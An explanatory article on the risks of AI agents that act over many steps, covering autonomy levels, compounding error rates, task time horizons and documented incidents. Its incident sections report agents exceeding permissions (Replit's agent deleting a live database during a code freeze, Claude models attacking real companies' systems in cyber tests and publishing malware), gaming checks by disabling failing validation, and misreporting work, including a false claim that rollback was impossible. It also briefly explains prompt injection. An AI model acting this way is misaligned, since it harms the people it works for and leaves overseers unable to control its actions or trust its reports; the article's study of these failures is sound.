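# Risks from AI agents that act over many steps and interact with one another

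## What is an AI agent, and what does acting without step-by-step approval mean?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Companies now sell agents that plan trips, manage calendars, answer customers and write software. Many take a long series of actions between one message from a person and the next, so a mistaken action can take effect before anyone has looked at it. Some also work with or against other agents, and one agent can act on what another produces.

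The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two company definitions: OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. For questions of risk, the disagreement that matters is over supervision. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition, so software that asks before every click would not count as an agent. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, require only that people check much less often than the agent acts. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, leave supervision out of the definition and treat it as the developer's choice. Their approach is more useful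 here because a firm can run the same agent with a person checking everything or nothing.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a woman tells her agent to move Thursday's dentist appointment to a morning next week. Each action the agent takes is a step, and everything from the first step to the last is a run. The run might go like this:

1. The agent opens her calendar and finds the appointment, on Thursday at 3 p.m.
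2. It searches her email for the clinic's confirmation, which contains a booking number and a link.
3. It opens the link. The clinic's page lists two free mornings, Tuesday and Wednesday.
4. It compares both with the calendar. She has a meeting on Wednesday.
5. It submits the form for Tuesday. The page confirms the change and adds that the clinic will take a £25 fee from her card, because she gave less than 48 hours' notice.
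6. It corrects the calendar entry, then writes to her that the appointment is now on Tuesday at 8.30.

She has read one sentence. The first four steps only gathered information, but the fifth incurred a fee, and she will now learn of it only if the closing message mentions it.

An agent's steps all come from one short cycle, the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a finished reply or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request, and control returns to the user only at that point. According to Bolin,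 the model can make hundreds of tool calls between the user's request and the final reply. Because the prompt keeps growing and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, Codex eventually replaces the long history with a condensed version and continues from that.

This loop doesn't require a person. Anyone who wants a person to approve actions has to add a check, most naturally after the model requests a tool and before the program uses it. Codex has such a check, with instructions in its prompt on when to ask the user for permission to run a command.

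A chatbot given the dentist errand would explain how to change the booking, or draft an email to the clinic. She would read the draft and decide whether to send it. A person sees every output before anything happens outside the conversation. Syed and colleagues write that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent with access to a bank account or a clinic's systems may turn the same error into an action that is hard to undo, and may repeat it before anyone notices.

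In current products, the line between answering and acting is blurry. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 leading agents, points out that ChatGPT's single chat window covers everything from answering a question to acting on websites, so users may not foresee which requests will trigger real actions. Lassiter and Bent cite a user study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent and hesitated to type anything because they were unsure how far it would go in response. The study's term for this hesitation is "prompt gambling".

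### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must approve or can intervene. Approval is a person's consent to a particular action before the agent carries it out. The dentist errand allows at least three levels of autonomy. The agent could stop for consent before each of the six steps, which would take her about as long as phoning the clinic. It could stop only before step 5, which commits her to something. Or it could complete all six steps without stopping and leave her to review the result.

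Engineers graded automation in this way long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation to show that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. For agents, the framework adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, which are defined by the role left to the user. To show that the levels do not depend on how capable the agent is, Feng and colleagues keep the model, its tools and its computer the same and describe how, at each level, the agent would handle a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

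| Level | User's role | What happens with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports and completes code | Direct everything; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; the agent reads reports while the user analyses data | Take over any part of the agent's work at any time |
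| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which literature to pursue | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work and stops only for a login, a missing key or a sign-off, such as on the report's format | Approve, refuse, supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis and charts | Read the activity log; press an emergency off-switch |

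An agent that needs the user to approve every step is close to level 1. At level 4 the user approves some steps, and at level 5 the user only reviews the work at the end. Levels 2 and 3 are more about how the user and the agent share work than about approval.

The scale measures how much the agent leaves the user out, but gives little indication of how much damage the agent could do. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this by comparing an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which may run unattended in the background all day, with an agent that has many powerful tools but may ask for feedback at every turn. The first has more autonomy but is less worrying. Neighbouring levels can also differ little in risk. Feng and colleagues note that if a level 4 agent can earn money on its own after a single click of approval, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent that needs no click. Their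 "user" may also be an AI agent, so a system could be rated as closely supervised even if no human is supervising it.

Level 4 depends on judging which actions are consequential enough to stop for, which is hard to automate. In the dentist errand, submitting a web form looks routine until a fee appears on the page.

### Four terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers or principals do not want. It need not be sinister. The dentist agent would have shown misalignment if it had cancelled the Wednesday meeting to free up the slot.

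Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Syed and colleagues call this "specification gaming" and give the example of an agent that marks a task as complete without solving it.

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. This works because the agent loop adds tool results to the same running text as the user's request, and current models, as Syed and colleagues explain, do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. A chatbot user would have to paste in the planted instructions, but an agent fetches them during its normal work.

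A sandbox is a restricted computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. It may not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin writes that the sandbox in Codex covers the command-line tool that Codex supplies, but tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

### Several agents at once

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another. People build such systems on purpose in two main ways.

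In some multi-agent systems, a coordinator divides a task, gives the parts to helper agents and combines the results. Feng and colleagues describe a chatbot that receives a medical question and calls on a second agent with specialist knowledge. The coordinator uses the helper much like any other tool, sending a request and receiving a result. The person who asked the question may not see any of the helper's steps.

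In the other design, agents work on one task as peers, with none in charge. For example, several models might answer the same question and criticise one another's answers until they agree. Syed and colleagues say that hierarchies are prone to failures that cascade from agent to agent and to confusion over whose instructions to follow, while peers are prone to converging on a wrong answer.

In a third arrangement, the agents work for different people or organizations, and no single designer is responsible for the whole system. The woman's agent might deal with the clinic's booking agent when she wants a morning appointment and the clinic wants to fill its empty afternoons. Other examples are agents that buy, sell or bid against one another in a market, and agents that exchange messages on an open network.

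Agents can also interact when nobody meant them to. If a hundred patients each have an agent that reloads a clinic's page every few seconds to check for a cancelled appointment, the agents may severely slow the site without ever communicating with each other. Two agents belonging to one person can overwrite each other's changes to a file. Opportunities for such conflicts are increasing. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of usage data by Johnston, Holtz and other OpenAI staff and university researchers, reports that more than 10 percent of Codex users have three or more agents running at the same time at some point each week.

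Agents that meet by accident often have no easy way to recognise each other. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents they studied had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six used browser identification that resembles that of an ordinary person using Chrome. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically so that websites can verify where the requests came from.

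### How far deployment has gone

OpenAI said on 30 September 2026 that its two agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, had more than 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). On 21 July the company had counted 10 million, as 鲍 reported in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*. If the July count was also weekly, the number of users grew 3.5-fold in ten weeks. It is still equal to only about 3 percent of ChatGPT's total of over 1.2 billion weekly users. Inside OpenAI, however, the average lawyer or recruiter already generates more than 85 percent of their AI output through Codex, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work*.

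Large firms are well ahead of smaller ones in scaling up AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. Of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said they were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent.

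Wider use of agents has not brought steadily wider autonomy. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat about changes to production, meaning the live systems that a business depends on. In July, 75 percent of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said that they let some of these changes through with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56 percent said so. Part of the fall may reflect differences in who responded, and the question combines firms that already do this with firms that only plan to. The surveys are weak evidence that firms are giving agents less autonomy, but they do suggest that plans are less settled than the July figure implied.

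The index by Staufer and colleagues is the fullest public account of how much freedom these products have, and describes the market as of 31 December 2025. The researchers chose 30 general-purpose agents from 95 candidates and recorded 45 facts about each from public documents, without testing the products. On the five-level scale, chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents worked at levels 4 and 5, and users had little chance to step in once a task was under way. On business platforms, people configure the agent by hand, at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent then often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change.

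Approval rules varied just as much. Some command-line agents asked before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents asked only at high-risk moments such as logins and payments. ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval at checkout. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, ran on its own once started. Staufer and colleagues found four autonomous agents with no documented way to stop a run.

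They also looked for eight facts per agent on safety, evaluation and social impact, 240 in all, and found no public information on 135 of them. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no information on testing by outsiders. Only four products had safety documentation for the agent itself rather than the underlying model. This distinction matters because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. The most autonomous types of agent had the largest gaps. For business platforms, 66 percent of the safety facts were missing, and for browser agents 60 percent, compared with 44 percent for chat assistants. Individual products differed even more. Claude Code had public information on all eight points, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it on only one.

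A blank in the index means the researchers found nothing published, and a developer may well run tests that it does not publish. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four offered substantive comments.

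## Why does risk grow with the number of unapproved steps?

A small chance of failure at each step becomes a large chance of failure over a long run. Suppose that each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, and that one failed step spoils the run. The agent then completes n steps without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent, the six-step dentist errand succeeds about 94 percent of the time, a run of 100 steps about 37 percent, and a run of 300 steps about 5 percent.

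If nine in ten errors are caught and fixed before they matter, only 0.1 percent of steps leave a lasting error, and the 100-step run succeeds about 90 percent of the time. The agent itself, a program that tests its work, or a person who approves its steps may catch an error. Without that person, the errors that only they would have noticed go uncorrected.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many steps a run can take before its success rate drops below a chosen level s. The answer is ln(s) / ln(1 − p), where p is the error rate per step. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at a 1 percent error rate and 693 steps at 0.1 percent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 lecture, where he declared today's type of language model "doomed" on a slide. Sinha and colleagues use much the same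 arithmetic to reach the hopeful conclusion that, once single steps are reliable, an improvement too small to stand out on a short test can multiply the length of task that a model can finish.

### The half-life model

Steps are an awkward unit for measuring a task, because one agent may need thirty commands where another needs three. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) instead measures a task by how long a person would take to do it. It uses results that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published for 170 tasks, mostly in software. A model with a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time fitted these results roughly as well as METR's own, more complicated curve.

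If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, each agent has a half-life h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On a task that takes a person time t, the agent succeeds with probability 2^(−t/h). Doubling the task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. The longest task on which an agent reaches a required success rate is h × ln(rate) / ln(0.5).

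At high success rates, METR's curve gives shorter task lengths than a constant risk would. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the tasks models complete 80 percent of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. A constant risk implies a ratio of about three. For an agent that succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks, the two approaches give the following results.

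| Required success rate | Longest task with a constant risk | Longest task on a METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 5 hours | 2.7 to 4 hours |
| 90% | about 2.4 hours | 0.9 to 1.8 hours |
| 99% | about 14 minutes | 2.5 to 10 minutes |

The bottom row is an extrapolation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring 99 percent reliability would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Cutting a half-hour task down to five minutes may therefore improve reliability less than either column suggests.

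### Why errors are not independent

People succeed at long tasks more often than a constant risk of failure would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant risk, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would be about 6 percent, but it was above 20 percent. Ord suggests that people may be better at going back to fix a part that failed. Or the graph may mix strong and weak workers, with the strong ones responsible for nearly all the successes on long tasks.

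The curves for AI agents are similarly hard to interpret because they combine tasks that differ in difficulty per minute. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in 2026 and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that METR's curves cannot establish such a decline. Even if the risk stays constant within every task, easy tasks will supply most of the successes at long lengths, and the combined curve will flatten as though the risk fell during each task.

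Repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's observation that in 83 percent of cases METR's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. METR reports something similar for GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent solved about a third of them every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 percent success rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks an agent gets, and an agent that fails a task will often fail it again.

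Zhao estimates from repeated runs that, for five leading models in METR's older set of tasks, the risk rose as a task went on. In the newer set, whether it rose depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Tasks whose difficulty has little to do with their length could produce the same pattern. Zhao argues that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to settle the matter.

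Sinha and colleagues did this with a very simple task. They gave each AI model a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each step the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total means the model carried out a known procedure incorrectly. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 percent within 15 steps. At a steady error rate of 1 percent per step, it would have taken 69 steps to fall that far.

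To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers to contain errors at a rate they chose, then measured its accuracy at step 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more likely the model was to get the next one wrong. The largest models were nearly perfect at step 100 when the record had no errors, but they also got worse when it did. Sinha and colleagues suspect this happens because language models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

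Models that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do more additions at once while still getting them right 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered directly managed no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its score would imply about one error in 10,000 additions. These scores are a poor guide to error rates in real use, because they come from the leading models of 2025 and addition is far simpler than most work people give to agents. The planted-error result is a better guide, since Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in tests of web shopping and general assistance.

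If errors come in clumps, fewer runs go wrong than the simple formula predicts, but those that do go wrong are worse. Suppose an agent averages one error per 100 steps, but its errors always come five at a time. A burst then starts on one step in 500, and about 82 percent of 100-step runs contain no errors, compared with 37 percent when errors are independent. The remaining runs contain at least five errors each.

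Agents have become better at repairing their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs by an older and a newer model and found the newer one much more likely to change its approach after a mistake instead of repeating actions that had not worked. Strong agents now often correct an early mistake and finish the task anyway, so Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, did not rely only on an existing collection of failed runs that typically marked the first mistake in each.

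But an agent can repair only the mistakes it notices, and not every mistake produces an error message the way a crashing program does. If an agent books an appointment for the wrong Tuesday, it still receives a normal confirmation. Kwa and colleagues found that agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out the information they needed. The nine-in-ten repair rate in the opening example is therefore more plausible for writing code, where tests can expose a mistake within seconds, than for handling someone's correspondence.

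### How long a task can agents finish now?

METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for 16 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

By early 2026 the test was becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely. In March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the test contained few very long tasks. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

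*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results from a larger set of tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, which affects the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

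Success rates are much lower on work that people need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. Under the half-life model, the October rate corresponds to a half-life of roughly two to three and a half hours, less than a tenth of a 40-hour working week. One reason for the gap is that METR's original tasks were self-contained and could be checked by a program, while real tasks often depend on unwritten background knowledge.

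The kind of task matters as well as its length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. An average across such different tasks is of limited use for deciding whether to let an agent do one of them unsupervised.

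Faisal describes an analysis by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

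### From failure to harm

All these figures count failures, where a run doesn't deliver what the principal asked for, rather than harms, where someone ends up worse off. An agent that gives up on a programming problem inside a sandbox has failed without harming anyone. The dentist agent succeeded, but its principal lost £25 she had not agreed to pay.

The expected harm from a run is roughly the number of steps, times the chance that a step goes wrong and nobody corrects it in time, times the average damage when that happens. Two agents with the same error rate can therefore carry very different risks.

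Repairs offer less protection when some steps are irreversible. Sinha and colleagues call self-correction promising for tasks where mistakes are "easy to undo". Editing a draft fits that description better than sending a payment does. In the earlier 100-step run, each step had a 1 percent error rate and nine in ten errors were repaired. If five of those steps are irreversible, so that nobody can repair an error there, the chance of a run with no lasting errors falls from about 90 to 86 percent. Those five steps then account for about a third of the lasting errors, and probably more than a third of the damage.

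How much damage a mistake can do depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read one patient's calendar may misread a date and give her a wrong answer. If it can edit the clinic's whole schedule, it may move several hundred appointments because of the same error.

The faster an agent works, the more errors it can make before anyone notices. Suppose an agent issues a wrong refund every ten seconds because it misapplies the refund rules. If nobody checks until the end of an eight-hour day, it will have issued 2,880 wrong refunds. A clerk who made the same mistake but took five minutes per refund would have issued 96. Checking every hour would limit the agent to 360, even if it were no more accurate.

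After noticing a bad result, someone has to find the step that caused it, which may be many steps back, and everything that followed from that step. Bi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, the best of the models they asked to diagnose failed runs, was correct about 18 percent of the time. Their own diagnostic tool did better, but on runs from hand-built agent systems it located the faulty step in only 22 to 34 percent of cases. Until someone finds that step, the principal may not know which other results to distrust.

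A more capable agent makes fewer errors on a given task, but people rarely keep giving it the same task. Suppose they always choose work that the agent completes successfully half the time. When its time horizon doubles, it still fails half the time, but each failed run covers twice as much work and may leave more changed files and sent messages to sort out.

Trust can also increase risk, even when failures become rarer. For example, an owner might let an agent that fails on one run in ten spend up to £100. If its replacement fails on one run in a hundred, the owner might trust it with £10,000. If a failed run loses the whole sum, the expected loss per run rises from £10 to £100, but only because the owner raised the limit by a larger factor than the failure rate fell.

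Greater skill also gives an agent more options when something blocks it. A weak agent that lacks a password has to stop, but a stronger one may find another way in that its principal never authorised, as agents did in real incidents during 2026. After one of these, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48 percent of cases, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none. So overreach doesn't have to grow with capability, at least in the situation the test reproduces.

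An agent can score zero failures in testing and still fail in rare cases. Even 300 trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 percent. More than 35 million people use OpenAI's agents each week. If each person started only one run, and one run in a million did serious damage, there would be about 35 seriously damaging runs a week.

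## How have single agents caused harm during long tasks?

In the best-documented cases, the agent caused harm while trying to finish its task, with no attacker involved, unlike in prompt injection. It exceeded its permissions, reported work it had not done, misread its surroundings or kept going when it should have stopped, often doing several of these in one run.

### Exceeding permissions

Replit runs a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 its agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Press reports and Lemkin's own posts give this sequence:

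1. Lemkin worked with the agent for nine days on a web app for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs puts the contents at 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.
2. He told the agent to freeze the code, which meant making no further changes. It also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", as SFist (2025) reports.
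3. The agent deleted the production database without showing him the change. If the software had held the command back until Lemkin approved it, he could have refused.
4. Lemkin returned to find the data gone. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version.
5. The rollback worked after all. Without a backup, the data would have been lost for good.

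Lemkin had asked for a form of approval in step 2, but an instruction in a prompt protects a database only if the model follows it. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit promised to make the freeze command hold, which suggests that nothing had enforced it before. According to Fortune (2025), Replit also began separating development databases from live ones and intended to add a planning-only mode for the agent. With separate databases, the same mistake would have destroyed a test copy instead of the live one.

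The backup helped only because Lemkin didn't act on the agent's claim that it was useless. Press accounts differ on the recovery. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Lemkin couldn't roll back the changes, although it also quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saying the company had backups. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. Lemkin himself confirmed that the rollback worked in a post of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces.

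Much of the coverage quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The model produced that explanation after the deletion, in reply to Lemkin's questions, so it is poor evidence of the cause. When Anthropic later questioned its own models about harmful runs, their answers changed with the wording of the question.

### Reporting success that did not happen

Besides giving false accounts of damage, as the Replit agent did, agents have falsely reported repairing it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case from September 2025 in which a developer asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service by adding new code and leaving the existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had undone the change and that a comparison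 of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there. The agent had also added a component without checking that it would run on that service. The component crashed the live system and forced an emergency rollback.

Al Hasan and Biswas drew on two kinds of source to find out how often such failures appear in public reports. They searched 68,816 papers from 22 academic venues and kept 185 that dealt with failures of AI-written code. They also collected 16,586 issues, the public bug reports that users file on the software platform GitHub, for 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as real safety failures. From both collections they built a taxonomy of 33 risk types in seven groups. Seven types were the most frequent in the bug reports:

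| Risk type | Meaning | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | The agent ignores an explicit instruction | 221 | 40% |
| Destructive operation | It permanently deletes data, code or files without authorisation | 134 | 24% |
| Authorisation bypass | It gets around an access control or permission limit | 100 | 18% |
| Contextual forgetting | It loses track of the state of the work or of earlier limits | 89 | 16% |
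| Deception | It claims, without evidence, to have done or checked something | 86 | 16% |
| Fabrication | It produces false evidence, such as a made-up test log | 53 | 10% |
| False assurance | It presents flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9% |

One incident can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. "Deception" and "fabrication" describe the agent's output, not its intentions. None of the 185 papers covered destructive operations, authorisation bypass, deception or fabrication, while ten covered copyright violation, which appeared in only one bug report. Researchers had concentrated on flaws in the code a model writes, while users were reporting what agents did to their computers.

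Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that unsafe actions and misleading reports often occur together. Among incidents that began with a request to fix a bug, they recorded 155 unauthorised modifications, 76 cases of deception and 60 of fabrication. An agent that can't fix the bug may make a change it shouldn't, such as disabling a failing check, and then report that the problem is solved. In one incident, an agent removed the error messages by commenting out the broken validation code so that it no longer ran.

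We cannot tell from the data whether breaking something makes an agent more likely to mislead users, or the reverse. Users are probably also more likely to file a bug report when an agent has done both, which would make the link look stronger than it is. But even if the two occur together by chance, the misleading report makes the harm worse, because a user who reads that everything is in order has no reason to check. Failing to warn the user can have the same effect. One agent set up a cloud database at $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data without mentioning the cost, and the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400.

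### Misreading the environment

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Such tests measure how much a model could help an attacker, so Anthropic ran them without the cyber safeguards it uses in released products. A misconfiguration in the test environments, which the company Irregular had built, left the models connected to the internet, although every prompt stated that they had no access. None of the prompts listed which systems the model was allowed to attack.

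Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported the first three incidents. In September, Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examined the models' behaviour in much more detail. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it wrongly concluded | Harm | How the run ended |
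|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside systems belonged to the exercise | It took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company was part of the exercise | It extracted user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
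| Internal research model | It was inside a sealed replica of the internet | It entered outside systems and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was a simulation | It published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company. Because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional one and its website was reachable, the model inferred that the organisers had included it. When Anthropic stopped the recorded run at various points and questioned the model, it answered that the company was real 89 percent of the time and that it had authorisation 75 percent of the time. When asked who had granted that authorisation, it answered every time that nobody had.

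Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. The model acted against the company in about 69 percent of replays of the unaltered version. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference, but a notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The harmful mistake was therefore about what the model was permitted to do, and a sentence in the original prompt about which systems were off limits might have prevented it.

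Google's Gemini made a similar mistake in May 2026, also in an exercise run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and that the model entered the systems of three companies. It stopped once it identified them as real.

The model in Meta's case was Muse Spark 1.1. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and unnamed sources said that the model had altered the other company's internal environment. Irregular denied that the model had escaped from a sandbox and said the problem was the same one Anthropic had already disclosed. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment and its procedures for relaxing safeguards during tests. Both criticisms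 can be right, because even if an outside tester left the connection open, a developer that removes a model's safeguards can still check for itself that the test is isolated.

### Persisting when the task cannot be done

In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after getting stuck on its assigned target. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions without finding the hidden information. The research model's target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that was already in use.

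Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's testing software. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it searched more widely and broke into a machine unrelated to the exercise. The research model had no command for ending its run. When Anthropic replayed that run with a penalty-free way to quit, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When the replay started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. A working exit is therefore an easy safeguard to add, but it works best before the agent has found something else to try.

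Mythos 5 settled on publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most users of the Python programming language install software. It then spent most of the run trying to get an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered.

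To test that judgement, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, one at a time and without the preceding history. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its written reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions. The comparison overstates the difference, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original often didn't consider whether the results were real. Still, the original explicitly described 72 percent of the results as simulated.

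Another experiment inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. If agents in general behave like this, an instruction at the start of a run offers little protection hundreds of steps later. That would fit Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which reports that these failures usually came late, often hundreds of turns into a simulation.

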